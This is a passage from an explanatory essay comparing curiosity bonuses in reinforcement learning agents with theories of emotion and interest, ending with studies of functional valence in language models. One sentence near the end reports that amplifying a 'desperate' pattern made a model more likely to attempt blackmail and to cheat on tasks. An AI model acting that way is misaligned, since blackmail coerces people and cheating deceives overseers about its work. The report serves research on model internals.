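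The agent can learn arbitrary actions to earn its bonus, because the bonus depends on what appears on the screen and not on how the joystick moved. If a designer swapped left and right before training, the agent would learn the reversed movements just as easily. Rolls's rat shows the same flexibility with its tail.

Novelty may not be the agent's actual goal. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that an agent can receive a bonus for a state only after observing it, when it is no longer new. The agent learns to return to the edge of what it knows, and often finds something new from there by chance. Animals can't imagine exactly what they haven't seen either, but monkeys can learn that a particular familiar picture leads to a new one. An RND agent can learn something similar about a doorway, at least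 until the bonus for what lies behind it fades.

The agent fits the intervening-state criterion less well. Its policy uses the current screen to assign a probability to each movement, but doesn't receive the bonus as an input. The bonus takes effect later, when the learning procedure adjusts the policy using a batch of recent steps. If an expected bonus fails to arrive, its absence therefore doesn't affect the next movement. A policy with a memory might learn to respond to recent missed bonuses, but a novelty bonus doesn't guarantee that it will.

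Burda and colleagues' program partly meets the condition that different rewards produce different states, because it estimates future points and future novelty separately but adds the two estimates with fixed weights to train the policy. If points have twice the weight of novelty, a shortfall of 0.5 points changes the policy as much as a shortfall of 1 in novelty. On Rolls's account, the two disappointments would remain distinct states in an animal.

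In animals, a need can also change the value of one reward without changing another's. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers dropped clams and plastic toys into octopus tanks. Hungry octopuses touched the clams more than well-fed ones did, but hunger did not affect how eagerly they explored the toys. An RND agent has nothing like hunger that could raise the value of one reward alone.

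### The devaluation test

The remaining condition is that the goal controls the behavior. Psychologists test this by training an animal to press a lever for a food, letting it eat its fill of that food away from the lever, and then checking whether it still presses. If it does, it is acting from habit. Only the first opportunity to press counts, because after that the animal can learn that pressing now brings something it doesn't want.

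A similar test would work for an RND agent. Suppose it has learned that the left door leads to a room with a bonus of 1 and the right door to a room with a bonus of 0.4, so it goes left 90% of the time. The experimenter pauses the game and trains RND's predictor on pictures of the left room until the bonus there is zero. This resembles feeding the animal away from the lever, because the reward loses its value while the policy stays the same.

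When the game resumes, the agent should still go left 90% of the time, because its choice depends on the screen and the policy network's weights, and neither has changed. It will therefore probably fail the test, and it can correct itself only by visiting the left room again. If a simple learner reduces its estimate by a tenth of the error on each visit, the estimate after n visits is 0.9ⁿ. The estimate falls below 0.4, the value of the right-hand room, after nine visits.

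An agent that works out the consequences of each action before every move should pass. It would look up the current bonus for both rooms, find 0 on the left and 0.4 on the right, and go right immediately. Some programs with a world model instead use imagined experience to train a policy. They would keep going left at first, but this training could correct the mistake without a visit to the room.

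Animals also fail the test after long training, so an agent that failed it would still resemble an animal in some respects. Rolls argues that animals have both a habit system and a system that tracks the goal, and that emotion belongs mainly to the second. A standard RND agent has only the equivalent of the habit system, even at the start of training, when an animal would still be pursuing the goal.

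Novelty also makes the test harder to interpret than food does, because a novelty bonus falls with every visit while a food keeps its value from day to day. The agent's habits are therefore always slightly out of date, and experimenters would have to run the test soon after the agent found the room. Large networks might also learn to plan internally without being designed to, so running the test would be better than relying on the argument from the program's structure.

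### After the bonus has gone

Many designers use an intrinsic reward only for training. The two networks that produce the random network distillation (RND) bonus serve only this purpose, so a designer could delete them from the finished agent without changing its behavior. The agent might still search rooms efficiently, but it would receive no bonus for finding a new room and would not register a missing bonus when it failed to find one.

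A trained agent differs greatly from an animal, whose rewards continue to affect it after it has learned a task. The agent may keep exploring out of habit, but it no longer receives a reward for novelty. On Rolls's theory, it therefore has no emotion about novelty. On Broekens's theory, it could have joy or distress only if the program kept comparing its estimates with new rewards.

Agents that continue to learn are better candidates for being emotion-like. In 1990 Richard Sutton designed Dyna-Q+, an agent whose bonus for a state grows with the time since its last visit. Ady and colleagues mention it as an exception to the usual bonuses, which fade and do not return. The growing bonus can lead Dyna-Q+ back to a place it has not visited for a long time, which is useful if the place may have changed. The agent also uses a model of its surroundings, so it can plan a route back even from far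 away.

### What does a curious creature want?

Researchers still dispute whether interest is an emotion. The psychologist Paul Silvia argues that it is, and traces it to two appraisals. People find something interesting when it seems new or complicated and they think they can understand it. Television static may seem new, but people don't think they can understand it. RND and other novelty bonuses capture only the first appraisal. Rewards for learning progress come closer to capturing both, since an agent makes no learning progress on static.

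*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a philosophy paper, leaves open whether curiosity and interest are emotions but counts both as affective states, along with moods, desires, pleasure and pain. It describes the traditional view that a curious creature wants to know something, which seems to require a concept of knowledge that a rat may lack. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others have suggested instead that a curious creature has a desire-like attitude toward a question, such as what is in the box, but a bee exploring around its hive may not be able to represent even a question.

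The motoric theory needs neither knowledge nor questions as ideas in the creature's mind. In outline, curiosity works like this:

1. The brain fails to recognize something or predict what will happen, and produces a signal of ignorance.
2. The signal triggers urges to look, approach, sniff or handle.
3. The brain predicts the results of these movements and gives them a value, which competes with other values such as fear.
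4. If the creature investigates, learning is rewarding and the signal weakens.

For example, a female chimpanzee hears the top-ranking male threaten an adolescent. She can predict who will win, so she goes on with what she was doing. When she hears the second-ranking male threaten the top one, she can't predict the winner, so she looks up to watch. She doesn't need to think about her own ignorance to want to watch, just as a hungry animal can want to eat without thinking about nutrients.

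The error of an RND predictor is a little like the signal of ignorance. It indicates what is unfamiliar, and the agent can use it without any concept of knowledge. In the motoric theory, however, ignorance prompts the search and learning provides the reward, while RND rewards the agent for reaching something unfamiliar, whether or not it learns anything there. A reward for learning progress is closer to the theory's reward for learning, but it doesn't supply the initial prompt to search, because an agent has to begin learning before it can measure progress. A program might come closest to the theory by using ignorance to choose where to look and learning progress as the reward.

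### Knowledge or information?

Nagel argues that curiosity aims at knowledge rather than information. A screen of static contains a lot of information in the technical sense, but there is nothing in it to know. Knowledge must also be true, so a creature that comes to believe something false has not satisfied its curiosity, even if it thinks it has.

By this standard, information gain is an imperfect reward for curiosity. It is never negative, so an agent can receive it even when an observation misleads it. The counting agent in the coin example correctly expects heads half the time at first. If the first toss lands heads, its estimate rises to two-thirds, which is wrong, but it still receives a reward of 0.28 bits. Over many tosses, the errors tend to cancel out and the estimate approaches the truth. Mittal and Gupta's reward, which measures improvement on a fixed set of examples, is closer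 to Nagel's view because the agent loses reward when its predictions get worse.

Nagel proposes that surprise acts as the reward. A creature learns by correcting its mistaken predictions, while curiosity keeps leading it to situations where its predictions will fail. The two processes oppose each other, and this speeds up learning. Nagel supports this with a 2016 experiment by Hsee and Ruan, who left people in a room with 30 trick pens. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a mild electric shock, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers might. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones combined.

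The pens are good evidence that uncertainty attracts people, but each pen could surprise them only until they had tried it. Nagel suggests that reinforcement learning would teach an agent to give up small surprises, such as coin tosses, for larger ones later. But random pictures can offer more surprise than an unexplored room, and they never run out. This is a problem for the proposal that surprise is the whole reward, if curiosity aims at knowledge.

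An agent can also gain knowledge without curiosity. Nagel's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess with no reward except for winning. Chess players can see the whole board, and games end after about 40 moves on each side. Animals see only part of their surroundings and may wait much longer for a reward, so they benefit more from a drive to learn. Nagel also argues that a trained agent has knowledge in the philosopher's sense if its estimates are stable because they are true. If that is right, it would apply to AlphaZero as much as to a curious agent.

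### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Ady and colleagues focus on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. In their example, a reader buys a mystery novel, stays up late to find out what happened, and returns to the shop for a different mystery. Ady and colleagues identify five properties of this kind of curiosity, which the table compares with machine rewards.

| Property | In the reader | In artificial agents |
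|---|---|---|
| Directed at a known unknown | Reads on to learn who did it | Rare with simple bonuses; planning toward uncertain outcomes comes closer |
| Ends when satisfied | Doesn't reread the solution to find it out again | Information gain can vanish after one observation; novelty bonuses usually fade slowly |
| Voluntary exposure | Seeks out books that raise new questions | Not built into standard bonuses |
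| Transience | May forget the question when distracted | Mostly absent; some agents abandon a goal after a time limit |
| Coherent long-term learning | Builds on earlier reading | Partly present in agents that follow learning progress to harder tasks |

The second property is the easiest to show with numbers. If an agent knows that a switch either always works or never does, it learns which from one press, and further presses yield no information gain. A visit-count bonus falls only from 1 on the first visit to 0.71 on the second and 0.58 on the third, so the agent still gets a sizable reward for returning when it has nothing left to learn.

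The first and third properties depend on separating the moment that creates curiosity from the moment that satisfies it. A dark stain on a wall in chapter one of a novel may make the reader curious, but rereading the description won't explain the stain, because the answer is on another page. Most intrinsic rewards don't make this separation. They reward the surprising observation itself, which draws the agent back to whatever surprised it.

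Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of the properties to show that the separation is possible. In a small grid world, reaching certain places made the agent curious about a target elsewhere. Its curiosity ended when it reached the target. Over time, it learned to prefer the places that had made it curious. The demonstration is limited because the researchers wrote the rules for what the agent didn't know. Getting an agent to recognize gaps in its own knowledge is the hard part, and they left it for later work.

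Human experiments support some of the properties better than others. Golman and colleagues gave people difficult puzzles and offered them the solutions either immediately or a day later. Those who had to wait were less willing to do extra work for the answer, as expected if curiosity is transient. But there is little direct evidence that curiosity ends as soon as people get an answer. In one study, people who were curious about one trivia question tended to be more curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues explain this as readiness for a new question, which is plausible but hard to test.

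Researchers also disagree about how curiosity feels. Many describe it as an unpleasant state that an answer relieves, but Silvia has argued that there is little evidence for this. If curiosity is unpleasant, an agent modeled on it should be penalized while a question remains open, but most designers add a reward for novelty instead. This reward is usually added to the agent's score, whereas curiosity and other rewards don't seem to combine this way in people. Ady and colleagues cite evidence that paying people can reduce their curiosity.

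### Objections to Rolls's definition

These comparisons depend heavily on how one defines emotion, and Rolls's definition is broad. Broekens objects that pain is unpleasant but is not an emotion, because pain, like sweetness, is a signal with a fixed meaning, whereas an emotion is a response to a change in one's situation. If Broekens is right, a novelty bonus is more like a sweet taste than a feeling of interest. Rolls can reply that pain is the punisher and that the emotion is the state it produces, such as fear of more pain. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the pain and the emotion are often hard to separate.

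A simpler worry is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. A program with a table of visit counts and a map of 36 squares could pursue novelty by any available route and pass the devaluation test if it replanned at every step, but few people would say it had emotions. Someone who accepts Rolls's definition could reply that the program has something with the same function as one very simple emotion, and that this is a modest claim. The program would have one or two goals, whereas Rolls thinks animals may have about a hundred.

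Other theories tie emotion to the body. William James believed that people feel afraid because they sense their own racing heart and running legs, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has made the related argument that bodily signals help people make decisions. A video-game agent has no bodily signals, so on these theories it can't have human-like emotions. Rolls replies with studies of people whose bodies send the brain less information than usual. Patients with spinal injuries still reported emotions. Patients with pure autonomic failure, whose nerves no longer adjust functions such as heart rate normally, did as well as others on a gambling task that researchers use to test emotional decisions.

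This is good evidence that emotion doesn't need constant feedback from the body. It is weaker evidence about a program that has never had a body, since the patients had years of normal experience before they became ill or were injured. Broekens, who wants his theory to apply to machines, still describes emotions as grounded in bodily sensations.

Jaak Panksepp, whose work showed that rats can play without a cortex, argued that emotions come from a few basic systems deep in the brain, including ones for seeking and for play. If emotions are these particular systems, a program can imitate their effects but can't have them. Rolls objects that Panksepp's evidence came largely from stimulating the brainstem, which produces fairly fixed behaviour such as flight. Rolls doesn't count such behaviour as emotional because it doesn't require a goal. But rats will press a lever for the chance to play,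 so play, at least, seems to qualify as an emotional goal under both theories.

### Function and feeling

Even if intrinsic rewards functioned exactly as emotions do, that would not settle whether an agent feels interest or boredom. Rolls thinks an animal can learn about goals, pursue them and respond to their loss without being conscious of any of it. On his theory, conscious emotion also requires a system that can think about its own thoughts.

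Rolls argues that the ability to think about one's own thoughts helps a person correct a plan that has failed. For example, someone might reason that if they help Anna, she will introduce them to Ben, and Ben will offer them a job. If the plan fails, they have to examine the plan itself and keep track of who was supposed to do what to find the faulty step. Rolls calls this higher-order syntactic thought, where "syntactic" refers to the rules that keep the parts of a thought in their proper relations. He suggests that it feels like something to have such thoughts, and that emotions become conscious when the system that produces these thoughts deals with them.

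Rolls proposes that thinking about one's own thoughts makes an emotion conscious, but describes this as a hypothesis that should not have practical implications yet. The evidence is also indirect. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which has connections to language areas, reduces the emotions people report, while damage to the amygdala has much less effect. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that it is correct.

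If the theory is right, adding a novelty bonus to an agent brings it no closer to feeling, because the bonus changes what the agent seeks but doesn't let it examine its own plans. A system that could examine and correct its plans might have no intrinsic reward.

Researchers now make the same distinction when they study language models. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) defines functional valence as a state that has the causes and effects of feeling good or bad, whether or not anyone feels it. Williams considers it necessary but not sufficient for the capacity for pleasure and suffering, and assesses three recent studies that claim to have found something like functional valence in language models.

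Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to move through a maze presented only as text. Squares with "gold" gave a reward, squares with "mould" gave a penalty, and each ordinary step carried a small penalty. They studied how this training changed the model's internal activity and reported what they call a functional welfare axis. All the rewards came from the task, so the study concerns the effects of reward in general, not of curiosity.

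Another study, by Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, found patterns of activity in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in tests and to cheat on tasks. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for users and for people in stories, which suggests that they represent the idea of an emotion, whoever has it.

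Williams argues that none of the three studies clearly separates functional valence from related things such as preferences, judgements of value and role-play. A model might represent mould as bad, for example, without entering a state that works like displeasure. Similarly, an RND agent's high estimate of a doorway's value shows only that the agent has learned where bonuses are likely. To show a state that works like interest, researchers would need evidence that finding something new also changes what the agent attends to, remembers or does next, before any further training.
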